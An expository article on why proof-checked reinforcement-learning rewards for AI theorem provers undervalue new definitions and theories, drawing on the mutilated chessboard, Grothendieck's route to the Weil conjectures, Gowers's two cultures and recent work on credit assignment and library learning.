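# Rewarding new definitions and theories in automated mathematics

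## Definitions, theorems and how proving systems are rewarded

Automated mathematics is the use of computer programs to find and check mathematical results. As of late 2026, the strongest of these programs are AI models, which developers train mostly by rewarding them for writing proofs of given statements that pass a computer check. Mathematicians also build theories, meaning the definitions, frameworks and reformulations that make many results easier to state and prove. A reformulation restates a known problem so that other methods apply to it. A computer cannot check whether a definition was worth making, and researchers have not settled how to reward a program for a good one.

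### Definitions, conjectures and theorems

A definition names an object or property built from existing notions. For example, "A whole number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k" is a definition (whole numbers here start at 0). A conjecture is a statement that someone proposes without a proof. A proof is a sequence of steps that derives a statement from axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules, and a theorem is a statement that has a proof. For example, it is a theorem that the square of an odd number is odd, and the proof is a line of algebra: (2k + 1)² = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Despite its name, it was a conjecture from the seventeenth century until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s.

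*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that stores a growing body of mathematics as a graph of definitions, conjectures and theorems. A successful proof turns a conjecture into a theorem, and a successful disproof marks it as false. A definition's status doesn't change after it joins the graph, because there is nothing about it to prove. Whitehead and Russell (1910) explained why in the first volume of *Principia Mathematica*. They wrote that a definition is neither true nor false, because it is "the expression of a volition, not of a proposition", meaning a decision to use a word in a certain way.

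Logicians usually require a legitimate definition to meet two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) states exactly. Let L be a language with its rules of proof, and let L⁺ be the same language with a new term and its definition added. Eliminability requires that every formula of L⁺ be provably equivalent, in L⁺, to some formula of L, so the new term can always be translated away. Conservativeness requires that every formula of L that is provable in L⁺ already be provable in L, so the definition proves nothing new in the old language.

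Suppose a definition calls a number x "small" when x > y and x < 10, but doesn't fix y. Then 5 is small (take y = 0) and 5 is not small (take y = 7). Adding this definition to arithmetic produces a contradiction. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the definition is not conservative. Replacing y with 3 makes the definition valid, though nobody has a use for it.

Whitehead and Russell called definitions theoretically superfluous, mere conveniences of typography, because one can always translate them away. But they also called the definitions the most important thing in their book. They argued that defining something implies a judgment that it deserves study, and that defining a half-understood idea can be an advance in its own right. Their example was Georg Cantor's definition of the continuum, which made precise the properties that people had only vaguely associated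 with the word. Neither of the two conditions tests for any of this. Mathematicians want a definition to have "fecundity", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's word, which depends on what comes afterwards.

### Lean and Mathlib

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), points out in *Lean* that definitions and proofs are written in the same language. Mathlib, Lean's main shared library, stores definitions and results that later work can reuse. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* describes how people use it. A user imports the definitions and theorems they need, writes a statement, and proves it using tactics, which are commands that carry out steps of reasoning. Lean then checks the proof, and if it passes, the theorem can be added to the library and used in other proofs.

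Lean translates everything, including definitions, into a minimal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks the result. The kernel's designers kept it small to make the whole system easier to trust, according to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to how the kernel works.

Both of the logicians' conditions have a counterpart in Lean. According to Lean's language reference, an ordinary definition adds a name that stands for a term, and the kernel may replace the name with the term, which is eliminability. A function that refers to itself must either come with a proof that it terminates or stay opaque to the kernel. Without that rule, someone could define f(n) as f(n) + 1, subtract f(n) from both sides, and obtain 0 = 1.

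Lean can confirm that a definition is well formed, but not that it is the intended one. Suppose a user defines "odd" by n = 2k + 3, where k is a natural number. Lean accepts this, although it leaves out the number 1. The theorem that the square of an odd number is odd still holds, since (2k + 3)² = 2(2k² + 6k + 3) + 3, so a checked proof of it would not expose the mistake. Lean is even less able to confirm that a definition is useful. Ordinary mathematics leaves division by 0 undefined, but formal systems often stipulate that any number divided by 0 is 0. This definition satisfies both conditions and avoids some awkward exceptions. It also yields the true but uninteresting theorem that two different numbers can give the same result when divided by the same number.

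Rothgang counts about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in Mathlib, many of them generated automatically. Lean checks that contributions are correct, and 28 human maintainers decide which to include. The raw count of definitions is a poor measure of progress. In *O(1000) definitions for Annals*, a discussion among Lean users, Commelin (2026) gave the February count as 124,201. Kevin Buzzard, another mathematician in the Lean community, had estimated that roughly a thousand definitions would be enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Mathlib has far more than that by raw count, but Commelin thought it was perhaps a tenth of the way there, which would mean something like a thousand library definitions for each one of the sort Buzzard had in mind.

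### The mutilated chessboard

In 1946 the philosopher Max Black published a puzzle that shows how useful one definition can be. Cutting two diagonally opposite corner squares off an 8 by 8 chessboard leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them all?

Trial and error is a poor way to find out whether dominoes can cover the board. A single domino can lie in 108 different places, the number of combinations is astronomical, and Asvin G. (2026) observes in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* that the solver learns almost nothing from one failed arrangement about whether another would work. But every domino covers one white square and one black square, so a covering would need equal numbers of each. The two missing corners had the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no covering exists.

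The question doesn't mention colour, and the dominoes couldn't cover an unpainted board either. For a proof checker, the colouring can be written as a definition. If the rows and columns are numbered from 1 to 8, a square is white when its row number plus its column number is even. This definition meets both conditions, because "white" can always be replaced by the longer phrase and the definition adds no new facts about the board. A definition that calls a square white when its row number times its column number is divisible by 5 also meets them. Lean would accept either definition, but only the first solves the puzzle.

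Asvin G. distinguishes this kind of concept from a good player's sense of which moves look promising. That sense only changes the order in which the player tries existing moves, while the colouring adds a new move, counting the colours, which nobody could express in terms of placements alone.

In 1964 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the puzzle as a test for theorem-proving programs, calling it a tough nut. The usual encoding gives the program one true-or-false variable for each possible domino and requires that exactly one domino cover each square. Heule, Kiesl and Biere remark in *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* that this encoding doesn't include the colours of the squares. A program must therefore introduce colour itself before it can use it in a proof. Many solvers for such encodings rest on resolution, a rule that takes "A or v" and "B or not v" and concludes "A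 or B". Dantchev and Riis proved in *"Planar" Tautologies, Hard for Resolution* (2001) that every resolution proof for a board of 2n by 2n squares has size at least 2^Ω(n), so its length grows exponentially with the side of the board.

Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, ran the solver Kissat on a board of only 20 by 20 and got a proof of more than 65 million clauses, where each clause is one line of the proof. They then wrote proofs in a format that allows new variables defined from the old ones. Their new variables keep a running count, modulo 3, of the dominoes that cross from each column to the next, and each domino counts for 1 or 2 depending on whether its row number plus its column number is even or odd. This reintroduces the colouring in a form the proof format can handle. These proofs stay under a million clauses up to boards of about 140 by 140. The new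 variables could in principle be eliminated, like any other definition, but the 20 by 20 proof without them took more than 65 million lines. The solver did not find these variables itself; the researchers supplied them.

The human solution uses both the colouring and a language that can express counting. Heule and colleagues note that one can write the colours into the encoding by keeping only some of the constraints for each colour, but that this does not help resolution, because dropping clauses cannot shorten its proofs. The same formula becomes easy for a method that can count by adding up inequalities.

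The problem has another short solution besides the human one. Wherever two horizontal dominoes lie one directly above the other, two vertical dominoes would cover the same four squares, so a solver may assume without loss of generality that the horizontal pair never occurs. Ruling out this pattern and one other makes the problem easy for an ordinary solver. Heule and colleagues noticed the argument while reading proofs their program had generated, and they concluded that computers should be equipped to find their own short arguments instead of imitating human ones. If they are right, rewarding only concepts that humans already admire would miss some good ones.

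### Training on a proof reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding what it does, without showing it the right answer. Tsoukalas and colleagues apply its standard vocabulary to mathematics. The state is the mathematics available so far. An action adds something to it, such as a definition or a proof. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a rollout is one complete run of the policy. The reward is a number the program receives after an action. For a program that only proves theorems, the state is the theorem's statement and the proof so far, an action is the next proof step, and a rollout is one attempt at the proof.

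A proof reward is a training signal that pays when a proof of a given statement passes a check, and otherwise pays nothing. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, gets its signal from Lean in this way. Simplified, a round of training goes like this:

1. A statement goes in, written in Lean. It might be the theorem that no set of dominoes covers the mutilated chessboard.
2. The model writes several attempts at a proof. It draws each step at random according to its policy, so the attempts differ.
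3. Lean checks every attempt. An accepted proof scores 1 and a rejected one scores 0, however close it came.
4. The training algorithm updates the model, so that the steps in accepted attempts become more probable and the steps in rejected attempts less so.

In one common version of the last step, the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for its group. If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, the average score is 0.25. The algorithm then makes the two successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75 each, and the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25 each. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that statement.

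Suppose that one of the two successful attempts is forty lines long and defines white squares on line 3. The reward is a single number for the whole attempt, so it doesn't show how much line 3 contributed. Deciding how much credit each step deserves for a later success is called credit assignment. The simple rule above gives every line the same weight, including any detour that the proof did not need. It is just as crude with failures, because an attempt that defines the colours correctly but then makes an arithmetic mistake scores 0 for every line, including the correct definition.

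If, over many attempts, those that colour the board succeed more often than those that don't, training reinforces the colouring on balance, and to that extent a reward for proofs also rewards a definition. But the model has to come up with the colouring at least once before training can reinforce it. Many set-ups also discount later rewards, which weakens the reward for definitions because they tend to come early in a proof. In the formula that Tsoukalas and colleagues use, a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a success 100 steps later counts for about 0.37 of its value, and one 1,000 steps later for about 0.00004.

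The colouring also remains useful after the attempt ends, but those later uses earn no credit. The same definition shows that dominoes cannot cover any board with two squares of one colour removed. It also shows that a knight cannot start in one corner, visit every square of a full board once and finish in the opposite corner, because opposite corners share a colour and a knight, which changes colour with each move, would be on the other colour after 63 moves. The chessboard theorem also has a proof without colouring, due to Shmuel Winograd, which counts dominoes row by row and finds that their number would have to be even, when the board needs 31. Lean would score that proof 1, the same as the proof by colouring. A reward for proofs therefore tends to give the concept too little credit, and the question remains what signal could reward the colouring itself.

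## How Grothendieck's theories proved their worth

The chessboard colouring takes one line to define and proves useful a few lines later, but other definitions take decades to prove useful. In the 1950s and 1960s, Alexander Grothendieck, Jean-Pierre Serre and others rebuilt algebraic geometry, the study of shapes given by polynomial equations, on new definitions that fill thousands of pages. Much of this work aimed at the Weil conjectures, four statements about counting solutions that André Weil published in 1949. The last of them was proved in 1974. The dates are clear enough to work out, at each stage, what the definitions had helped prove and how much a reward for theorems would have credited them.

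### Weil's four conjectures

Arithmetic modulo 5 uses only the numbers 0 to 4 and replaces every result by its remainder on division by 5, so 3 × 4 = 2. Division by anything except 0 also works, which makes this number system a field, called F₅. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has 8 solutions in F₅. For x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the right-hand side is 1, 3, 1, 1 and 4. The squares in F₅ are 0, 1 and 4, so x = 1 gives no solution and every other x gives two values of y. Geometers add one point "at infinity" to complete the curve, for a total of 9 points.

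F₅ sits inside larger fields. Adding a square root of 2, which F₅ lacks, produces a field with 25 elements, and there is one field with 5ⁿ elements for every n. A formula in Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, gives the number of points over each of them. For this curve, with q = 5, it reads

Nₙ = 1 + qⁿ − (αⁿ + βⁿ),

where α and β are complex numbers whose product is q. Since N₁ = 9, their sum must be −3. Then α² + β² = (−3)² − 2 × 5 = −1, so the curve has 1 + 25 + 1 = 27 points over the field with 25 elements. It has 108 over the field with 125, and every later count follows from the first in the same way. Both α and β have absolute value √5, so the count never differs from qⁿ + 1 by more than 2√(qⁿ).

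The formula also describes a shape. If x and y range over the complex numbers, the solutions form the surface of a doughnut. Topologists describe a shape by its Betti numbers, which count its independent holes in each dimension. The doughnut's Betti numbers are 1, 2 and 1, for one connected piece, two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. The formula has one term of size 1, two of size √(qⁿ) and one of size qⁿ. Weil conjectured that something similar holds for every smooth variety, where a variety is the set of solutions of some polynomial equations, completed by its points at infinity:

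1. Rationality: a fixed, finite list of numbers gives all the counts. The number of points over the field with qⁿ elements is a sum of their nth powers, some with a plus sign and some with a minus.
2. Functional equation: for a variety of dimension d, replacing every number a on the list by qᵈ/a gives the same list.
3. Riemann hypothesis: every number on the list has absolute value q^(k/2) for some whole number k from 0 to 2d. (The name comes from an analogy with the older hypothesis about prime numbers.)
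4. Betti numbers: the list has as many numbers of size q^(k/2) as the kth Betti number of the shape that the same equations define over the complex numbers.

Weil put these statements on the last two pages of *Numbers of Solutions of Equations in Finite Fields*, an article he introduced as containing nothing new except perhaps its presentation. They were theorems for curves, but Weil could not prove them in higher dimensions and relied on examples. By one of the article's formulas, three-dimensional projective space over a field with q elements contains q⁴ + q³ + 2q² + q + 1 lines, which is 35 when q is 2. The coefficients 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 are the nonzero Betti numbers of the corresponding complex shape. Milne reports that the offhand tone misled one reviewer, who described the article as an exposition of known results.

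### The missing definition

Topology already had a tool that would explain most of this. A cohomology theory attaches to each space a series of vector spaces H⁰, H¹, H² and so on, whose dimensions are the Betti numbers. It also turns each map from the space to itself into a matrix for each vector space. In the 1920s Solomon Lefschetz showed how to use these matrices to count the map's fixed points, which are the points it leaves in place. The count is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix for H⁰, minus the trace for H¹, plus the trace for H², and so on.

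Counting solutions over a finite field also amounts to counting fixed points. In any field containing F₅, the solutions of x⁵ = x are exactly the five elements of F₅. So the Frobenius map, which raises both coordinates to the fifth power, fixes exactly the points whose coordinates lie in F₅. If Lefschetz's formula applied to the curve above, the three traces would be 1, α + β = −3 and 5, and the number of fixed points would be 1 − (−3) + 5 = 9. According to McLarty's study of Grothendieck's methods, *The Rising Sea* (2003), this approach would reduce the conjectures to two exercises in a graduate algebra textbook. That slightly understates the work required, since the Riemann hypothesis needs more than a cohomology theory.

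But Lefschetz's formula did not apply. The points of a variety over a finite field are isolated from one another, so they form no loops in the ordinary topological sense. Mathematicians had to define a new cohomology theory that worked for these varieties. Milne lists the properties it needed, including a rule for products of varieties and a duality between low and high dimensions. Serre noticed that its vector spaces could not have rational or real coefficients, which ruled out the most obvious candidates.

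Once someone has listed the properties a theory should have, a checker could reward a proof that such a theory exists. But the list is itself a definition, and Weil's article contains no such list and doesn't mention cohomology groups. Around 1955, Serre explained the conjectures to Grothendieck in terms of cohomology. Grothendieck later doubted that anyone besides the two of them had been deeply convinced that such a theory existed.

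### What each stage had proved

Suppose a scorer had kept Weil's four conjectures as its list of statements and paid one point for the first complete proof of each.

In 1955 Serre published *Faisceaux algébriques cohérents*, on coherent algebraic sheaves. A sheaf records which functions exist on each region of a space and how they fit together. For example, 1/x is a function on the line without the point 0, but not on the whole line. Sheaves gave Serre a cohomology theory for varieties, now a standard tool, and he suggested that it might help to define Betti numbers for them. But he knew that it was not the theory Weil needed. For a variety over F₅, the theory's coefficients also obey arithmetic modulo 5, so a fixed-point formula could at best give the remainder of the count on division by 5, which is 4 instead of 9. The scorer would have given the paper no reward, and a more generous scorer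 that rewarded any theorem would have rewarded the paper's theorems but not the introduction of sheaves into the subject.

Grothendieck's next step was more abstract. Mathematicians had one cohomology for topological spaces and another for groups. The two had similar properties but were constructed differently, and the standard textbook of 1956 had to leave out the topological one. In a 1957 article in the *Tôhoku Mathematical Journal*, Grothendieck defined abelian categories by listing properties of the maps between objects, without saying what the objects were. Any abelian category that met a few further conditions had a cohomology, and the two known kinds became special cases. Few if any other examples were known. McLarty writes that many people found the work, which expanded a few pages of definitions to 102, completely disproportionate to the problem.

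The scorer would again have given no reward, and the more generous one would hardly have done better. One of the article's results was that sheaves on any topological space have the property that the new cohomology requires. Grothendieck had learned a "really trivial" proof of this from Roger Godement more than a year before the article appeared. Anyone who rewarded the theorem would have valued the short proof as highly as the general theory.

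Grothendieck's next definition, the scheme, turns every commutative ring into a geometric space. A commutative ring is a number system, such as the integers, with addition, subtraction and multiplication but not necessarily division. The integers give a space with one point for each prime number and one more for the rational numbers. The equation y² = x³ + x + 1 defines a single scheme that contains the curve modulo each prime, along with the curve over the rational numbers. Schemes also merged two ideas that geometers had treated separately, a variety with coefficients in a given field and a family of varieties that changes with a parameter.

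The basic idea of schemes predated Grothendieck. Wolfgang Krull had lectured on it in Paris before the Second World War, and McLarty repeats the story that the expert audience laughed and Krull gave it up. Pierre Cartier later proposed an equivalent definition but kept to a narrower setting in his dissertation to avoid an overlong introduction. Serre told McLarty in 1995 that nobody invented schemes. In Serre's view, Grothendieck stood out because he believed the definition could work for every ring, while Serre himself thought the rings should meet some conditions. Under Grothendieck's approach, an 80-page paper by Serre grew into about 1,000 pages.

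By 1958, none of these steps had dealt specifically with the Weil conjectures, and the scorer's total was still zero. Grothendieck was already famous, but for a theorem, his far-reaching 1957 generalisation of the Riemann–Roch theorem, a classical result about functions on curves. He later wrote that it made him a star overnight.

In April 1958 Serre found a way to define the first of the missing groups, H¹. The usual topology on a variety has too few regions to detect loops, so Serre also allowed coverings that wrap around the variety several times, as one circle can wrap twice around another. Straight after Serre's lecture, Grothendieck told him that this would give the right cohomology in every dimension, but Serre was "absolutely unconvinced". Grothendieck's reason was that sheaf theory needs only a notion of covering, and the pieces of a covering do not have to be parts of the space.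 This idea led to étale cohomology, but only after a few years, because Grothendieck did not at first see how to begin.

Meanwhile, the scorer's first point went instead to Bernard Dwork, who proved rationality for all varieties in 1959. He used an elementary argument in p-adic analysis, a form of calculus built on divisibility by a prime p. Milne notes that this surprised everyone, because mathematicians had come to think that the proof required a cohomology theory.

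Michael Artin took up étale cohomology at Harvard in 1961, after asking Grothendieck whether he minded. He proved the first theorems that went beyond H¹ and changed the definition to use a wider class of coverings, which worked better than the one Grothendieck had taken from Serre. Artin and Grothendieck ran a seminar on the theory in 1963–64, and in 1964 Grothendieck proved a formula that expresses all the counts in terms of étale cohomology. This proved rationality a second time, which earned no further point. Duality in the new theory gave the functional equation, which earned the second point. The number of terms also matched each Betti number, but only a proof of the Riemann hypothesis could confirm that these were the terms Weil had meant.

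Pierre Deligne, a student of Grothendieck's, supplied that proof and so earned the last two points. Deligne's *La conjecture de Weil* (1974) has a short list of references, which includes Grothendieck's seminars, Lefschetz's 1924 book and a 1939 paper by Robert Rankin on a function of Ramanujan's. Using an idea of Rankin's, Deligne first proved a bound that was slightly too weak. For the numbers α that belong to the middle dimension of a variety of even dimension d, he showed that |α| is at most q^(d/2 + 1/2), where the conjecture requires q^(d/2). He then applied the same bound to the product of k copies of the variety. By the product rule of étale cohomology, αᵏ is one of the corresponding numbers for the product, so |α|ᵏ is at most q^(kd/2 + 1/2), and therefore |α| is at most q^(d/2 + 1/(2k)). Since k can be arbitrarily large, |α| is at most q^(d/2). The functional equation rules out anything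 smaller, and the other dimensions reduce to this case.

So Dwork earns one point, Grothendieck and his collaborators one, and Deligne two. Serre's 1955 paper, abelian categories and schemes earn no points at any date, although Deligne's argument takes place inside the theory they led to. Even if the scorer had passed some of Deligne's points back to Serre's paper, they would have arrived 19 years after the paper, and a training rule that discounts late rewards would have reduced them further.

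Mathematicians adopted schemes well before the theory helped prove the Weil conjectures. At the International Congress of 1962, Serre said that by algebraic geometry he meant the theory of schemes, as people had for several years. Grothendieck's formula came two years later, and Deligne's proof twelve years later. Experts had evidently judged schemes by something other than the Weil conjectures, perhaps by how much easier they made the rest of the subject. A reward for theory-building would have to measure whatever those experts were judging by.

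### The rising sea

Grothendieck described this way of working in *Récoltes et Semailles*, a memoir from the mid-1980s. He compared proving a theorem to opening a nut. One can hammer a chisel against the shell in different places until it cracks, or leave the nut in water for weeks or months until the shell is soft enough to open by hand. He also compared his approach to the sea advancing on hard ground. Nothing seems to happen, but eventually the water surrounds the ground and dissolves it. The water stands for a general theory that goes well beyond the original question.

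Deligne described a typical Grothendieck proof in similar terms, as a long series of trivial steps that somehow ends in a highly non-trivial theorem. Such a proof is hard to reward, because a judge who grades each step separately will grade them all low, and one who looks only at the final theorem can't tell which steps mattered.

Grothendieck used these images when looking back on his own success, and McLarty shows that he did not work by soaking alone. Grothendieck placed Serre among the hammer-and-chisel mathematicians, yet he also wrote that most of his ideas from 1955 to 1970 began with Serre. By McLarty's account, these included every major step towards the Weil conjectures. The coverings of 1958 are an example, since Serre felt that he had obtained H¹ by brute force. In a 1986 letter, which Steven Landsburg quotes in *The Generalist* (2014), Serre asked whether Grothendieck had left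 mathematics for some deeper reason than the fatigue of carrying so many thousands of pages.

Michael Harris argues in *Mathematics without Apologies* that curiosity about problems guides the growth of theories. In a passage that John D. Cook reproduces in *Problem solvers and theory builders*, Harris says that everything Grothendieck built addressed specific problems with old roots. Even the abstract 1957 article on abelian categories supports this, because it mentions the Weil conjectures when explaining why an older method was too restrictive.

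Krull's lecture comes closest to a comparison case. It contained much the same definition as Grothendieck's, with prime ideals as the points for any ring. Krull seems to have generalised simply because he could, with no hard problem to solve and without sheaves or the language of categories. McLarty suggests that the theory may have needed such a problem to survive. If so, the definition's value depended on the tools and problems around it and was hard to judge from its text alone.

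### The standard conjectures

Grothendieck had planned a different proof of the Riemann hypothesis. For curves like the one above, the proof uses a quantity that cannot be negative. The numbers α and β are the roots of T² + 3T + 5. For any integers m and n, m² + 3mn + 5n² is the degree of a certain map from the curve to itself, and a degree is never negative. Therefore 3² is at most 4 × 5, which implies that both roots have absolute value √5.

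The standard conjectures would supply a similar argument in every dimension. They concern algebraic cycles, which are combinations of the smaller varieties inside a given one. Under one group of the conjectures, certain operations on cohomology come from algebraic cycles, and under another, certain intersection numbers of cycles are always positive. Grothendieck wrote in 1969 that proving them and solving one other problem were the most urgent tasks in algebraic geometry. He had first stated them in a 1965 letter to Serre, in a form that a counterexample by Phillip Griffiths later disproved.

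Deligne proved the Weil conjectures without the standard conjectures, which Grothendieck had planned to use. Grothendieck's plan assumed the hard Lefschetz theorem, a property of étale cohomology, but Deligne deduced that theorem from his proof. Over finite fields, one of the standard conjectures also follows from the Riemann hypothesis part of the Weil conjectures, which it was meant to help prove.

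McLarty wrote in 2003 that nobody had proved the rest. In 2015, fifty years after the letter, Milne could list only a few proved cases of the first group, mainly abelian varieties (which generalise the curve above to higher dimensions) and certain surfaces. Almost nothing was known about the positivity statements over fields such as F₅, except for surfaces. The wider programme has still been productive, and McLarty connects it with the work for which Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal in 2002.

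This makes it hard to set a deadline for judging a theory. Étale cohomology would have counted as a failure in 1960, as would the standard conjectures in 2015. Waiting indefinitely is no better, because some theories never prove useful. Michael Atiyah, himself a theory-builder, complained in a 1984 interview about people who develop whole areas abstractly and cannot say what those areas are for. Grothendieck's case is famous because it succeeded, so it can't show how often large frameworks succeed.

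### Gowers's two cultures

*The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay Gowers wrote in about 1999, describes theory-building as much more fashionable than problem-solving. Gowers divides mathematicians roughly into theory-builders, who solve problems in order to understand mathematics better, and problem-solvers, who try to understand mathematics in order to solve problems. In his account, theory-builders tended to regard their own work as the core of mathematics and combinatorics, the study of finite arrangements, as peripheral. This affected careers too, because people from one culture make decisions about people from the other, and students may come under pressure to work in an area that doesn't suit them. Gowers works in combinatorics and was defending it, and he draws on experience rather than data.

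Gowers argues that combinatorics has a structure made of general principles instead of general theorems, in reply to the usual complaint that it is a collection of isolated results. The main example, due to Paul Erdős, proves that the lines joining every pair of 11 points can be coloured red or blue so that no five points have all their connecting lines the same colour. Suppose the colour of each line is decided by tossing a coin. Five points have ten lines between them, so the chance that all ten match is 2/2¹⁰, or 1/512. There are 462 ways to choose five points, so the average number of matching sets is 462/512, or about 0.9. Since the average is below 1, some colouring must have no matching sets, though the argument doesn't show which one.

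The same calculation for sets of k points shows that one can avoid a matching set on about 2^(k/2) points. Gowers says that this result is famous because it taught people to try a random example when the best one seems likely to be evenly spread out, not because of its difficulty or applications. Someone who has learned this principle can solve many problems that had looked impossible. But the principle is not a definition, and like many others of its kind it is too vague to be a theorem.

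A proof reward undervalues new proof techniques, just as it undervalues schemes. Aryeh Dvoretzky proved that symmetric convex bodies of high enough dimension have cross-sections that are almost ellipsoids. Vitali Milman later proved the same theorem by choosing the cross-section at random, using the fact that a quantity which depends smoothly on many small variables is almost always close to its average. According to Gowers, Milman's proof introduced many mathematicians to this idea, and huge numbers of papers followed. A proof reward would have given both proofs the same reward, or given the second nothing if the theorem was already in the library.

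Some principles eventually turn into definitions. Combinatorialists had a rough idea that every large graph (a network of points and lines) consists of a few random-like pieces. Endre Szemerédi's regularity lemma makes this precise, using an exact definition of "random-like". Other principles remain informal and useful.

A proof reward therefore undervalues theory-building. Mathematicians don't obviously undervalue it, since according to Gowers they gave it more prestige than problem-solving, and they adopted schemes before schemes had settled any of the Weil conjectures. The proof reward also gives problem-solvers too little credit, because it would reward Erdős for the theorem but not for the idea of trying a random example. An extra reward for definitions would help with schemes, but Erdős would receive none of it because he introduced no definition.

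## Why a reward for proofs underpays definitions

A proof reward scores one attempt at one theorem, but most of a good definition's value comes from its use in other theorems. The problem is worse for whole theories, which take far more work to build than a one-line colouring of a chessboard.

### The thirteenth problem

Suppose a theory takes 100 units of computation to build and then reduces the computation needed for each related problem from 12 units to 4. Building it for a single problem is wasteful, since that takes 104 units in total and solving the problem without the theory takes 12. But the theory saves 8 units on each problem, so it is worth building for thirteen or more. Twelve problems take 148 units with the theory and 144 without it, while thirteen take 152 with it and 156 without it.

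Training on a proof reward gives a prover no credit for work that would help with later problems. *SkillRise* (Lu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard way of training language-model agents treats each task as independent and discards the experience once the task is scored. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes a prover trained in much this way. Its reward is 1 if Lean accepts the finished proof and −1 otherwise, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes such pass-or-fail signals as typical. While working on a theorem, ByteDance's prover proves lemmas, which are smaller theorems that help to prove the main one, and it can reuse a lemma once Lean has accepted it. But it keeps the lemmas only in the text of that attempt, so they are gone when it starts the next theorem.

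A pass-or-fail reward doesn't depend on how much work an attempt takes unless the attempt hits its limit, which in ByteDance's experiments was about 64,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and 28 uses of a tool. With a limit of 50 units, the direct proof in the example passes, but an attempt that starts by building the theory reaches the limit and fails. With a limit of 200 units, both pass and get the same reward. Building the theory increases the reward only if it raises the chance of success within the same episode. For example, if a hard problem takes 250 units directly and 60 with the theory, building the theory first brings the total to 160, which is under the 200-unit limit. The chessboard colouring helps in the same way and takes little work to introduce.

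The reward can also discourage useful work on theories. Suppose that working on a theory takes time and lowers the chance of proving the current theorem from 30% to 25%, but would raise the chance of proving each of 20 later theorems from 30% to 50%. On average, the model would prove four more theorems later and 0.05 fewer now. Because the reward depends only on the current theorem, training makes the model less likely to work on theories.

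Rewards that penalize length undervalue definitions even more. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof's reward favours short proofs by subtracting a point for each step. When a step splits the goal into independent parts, only the longest part counts. For example, a theorem might split into thirteen parts of 12 steps each, and a theory that takes 100 steps to set up might shorten every part to 4. The theory would shorten the proof from 156 steps to 152 (ignoring the split itself), but the score would fall from −12 to −104 because the reward counts the 8 steps saved in only one of the thirteen parts.

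*ProofEvolve* (2026) reports a test of how much a prover loses when it can't keep its results from one problem to the next. The test used artificial families of lemmas, in which each later target builds on earlier ones. The system solved 19.8% of the targets when its library grew from one target to the next, and 7.3% when the researchers emptied the library before each target. They designed these families for reuse, so the gap on ordinary mathematics could be much smaller.

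A permanent library doesn't solve the problem by itself, because someone still has to put general results in it. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined TroVE and LEGO-Prover, two systems meant to learn reusable tools for mathematics, and found that neither directly reused what it had learned. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), concluded that LEGO-Prover's lemmas were too specific to help with other problems.

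The calculation so far favors theories, because the only burden it counts is the work of constructing them. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, point out that a new abstraction also takes up memory and adds options to every later search. In their rough model, a search with b options at each step and a proof D steps long takes time bᴰ. With ten options and twelve steps, that is a trillion. A definition that adds an eleventh option but shortens the proof to four steps cuts this to 14,641. On an unrelated problem, where the proof still takes twelve steps, the extra option makes the search about three times as long. A reward for proofs leaves out these later burdens as well as the later benefits, so it gives good definitions too little credit and doesn't penalize bad ones for the memory and search time they take up.

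### Late rewards and noisy credit

The obvious remedy is to make each episode span many problems, so that it includes a theory's later benefits. The first obstacle is discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a success 500 steps away counts for about 0.7% of its value. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* gives 1 as the usual discount factor for provers that work on one theorem at a time, so they mostly avoid this problem. Their total reward stays finite because a proof ends after finitely many steps, but anything that happens after the proof ends still doesn't count.

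When problems come in a sequence, whether the example theory is worth building depends on the discount factor. If each problem counts γ times as much as the one before, the savings over an endless series are 8 + 8γ + 8γ² + … = 8/(1 − γ). This exceeds the 100 needed to build the theory only if γ is above 0.92. If each problem takes 500 steps, the discount factor per step must be at least about 0.9998.

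Lu and colleagues built a system that does reward later benefits, though on household, shopping and science tasks in text environments, not in mathematics. Their model works through three related tasks in a row. After each of the first two, it rewrites a page of notes, the only thing it carries into the next task. Each attempt at a task earns that task's reward, and each rewrite earns the discounted rewards of the tasks that follow. The notes became more useful when there were more tasks in a row at test time. On the household tasks, the success rate rose from 83.6% in sequences of two to 87.5% in sequences of six, while methods without such notes showed no sustained improvement.

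That is close to what a reward for definitions would need to do, but over a very short horizon. The discount was 0.6 per task, so the first set of notes could earn at most 0.6 + 0.36 = 0.96 of a task's reward. With that discount, the example theory's savings would total 20 units even over infinitely many problems, a fifth of what the theory takes to develop.

*MemQ* (Liao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids penalising delay itself. Its agent stores a memory of each task and records which earlier memories it retrieved. When a task succeeds, credit passes back along these links and shrinks with each link, however much time has passed. A definition that nobody used for 500 problems would therefore lose no credit for the wait. It would still lose credit if its benefits arrived through a long chain of other concepts, as those of Serre's sheaves did. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that mathematicians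 think in abstractions ten or more layers deep. If credit halved at each layer, about a tenth of a percent would remain after ten layers. The links also record only that the agent retrieved a memory, not whether it helped.

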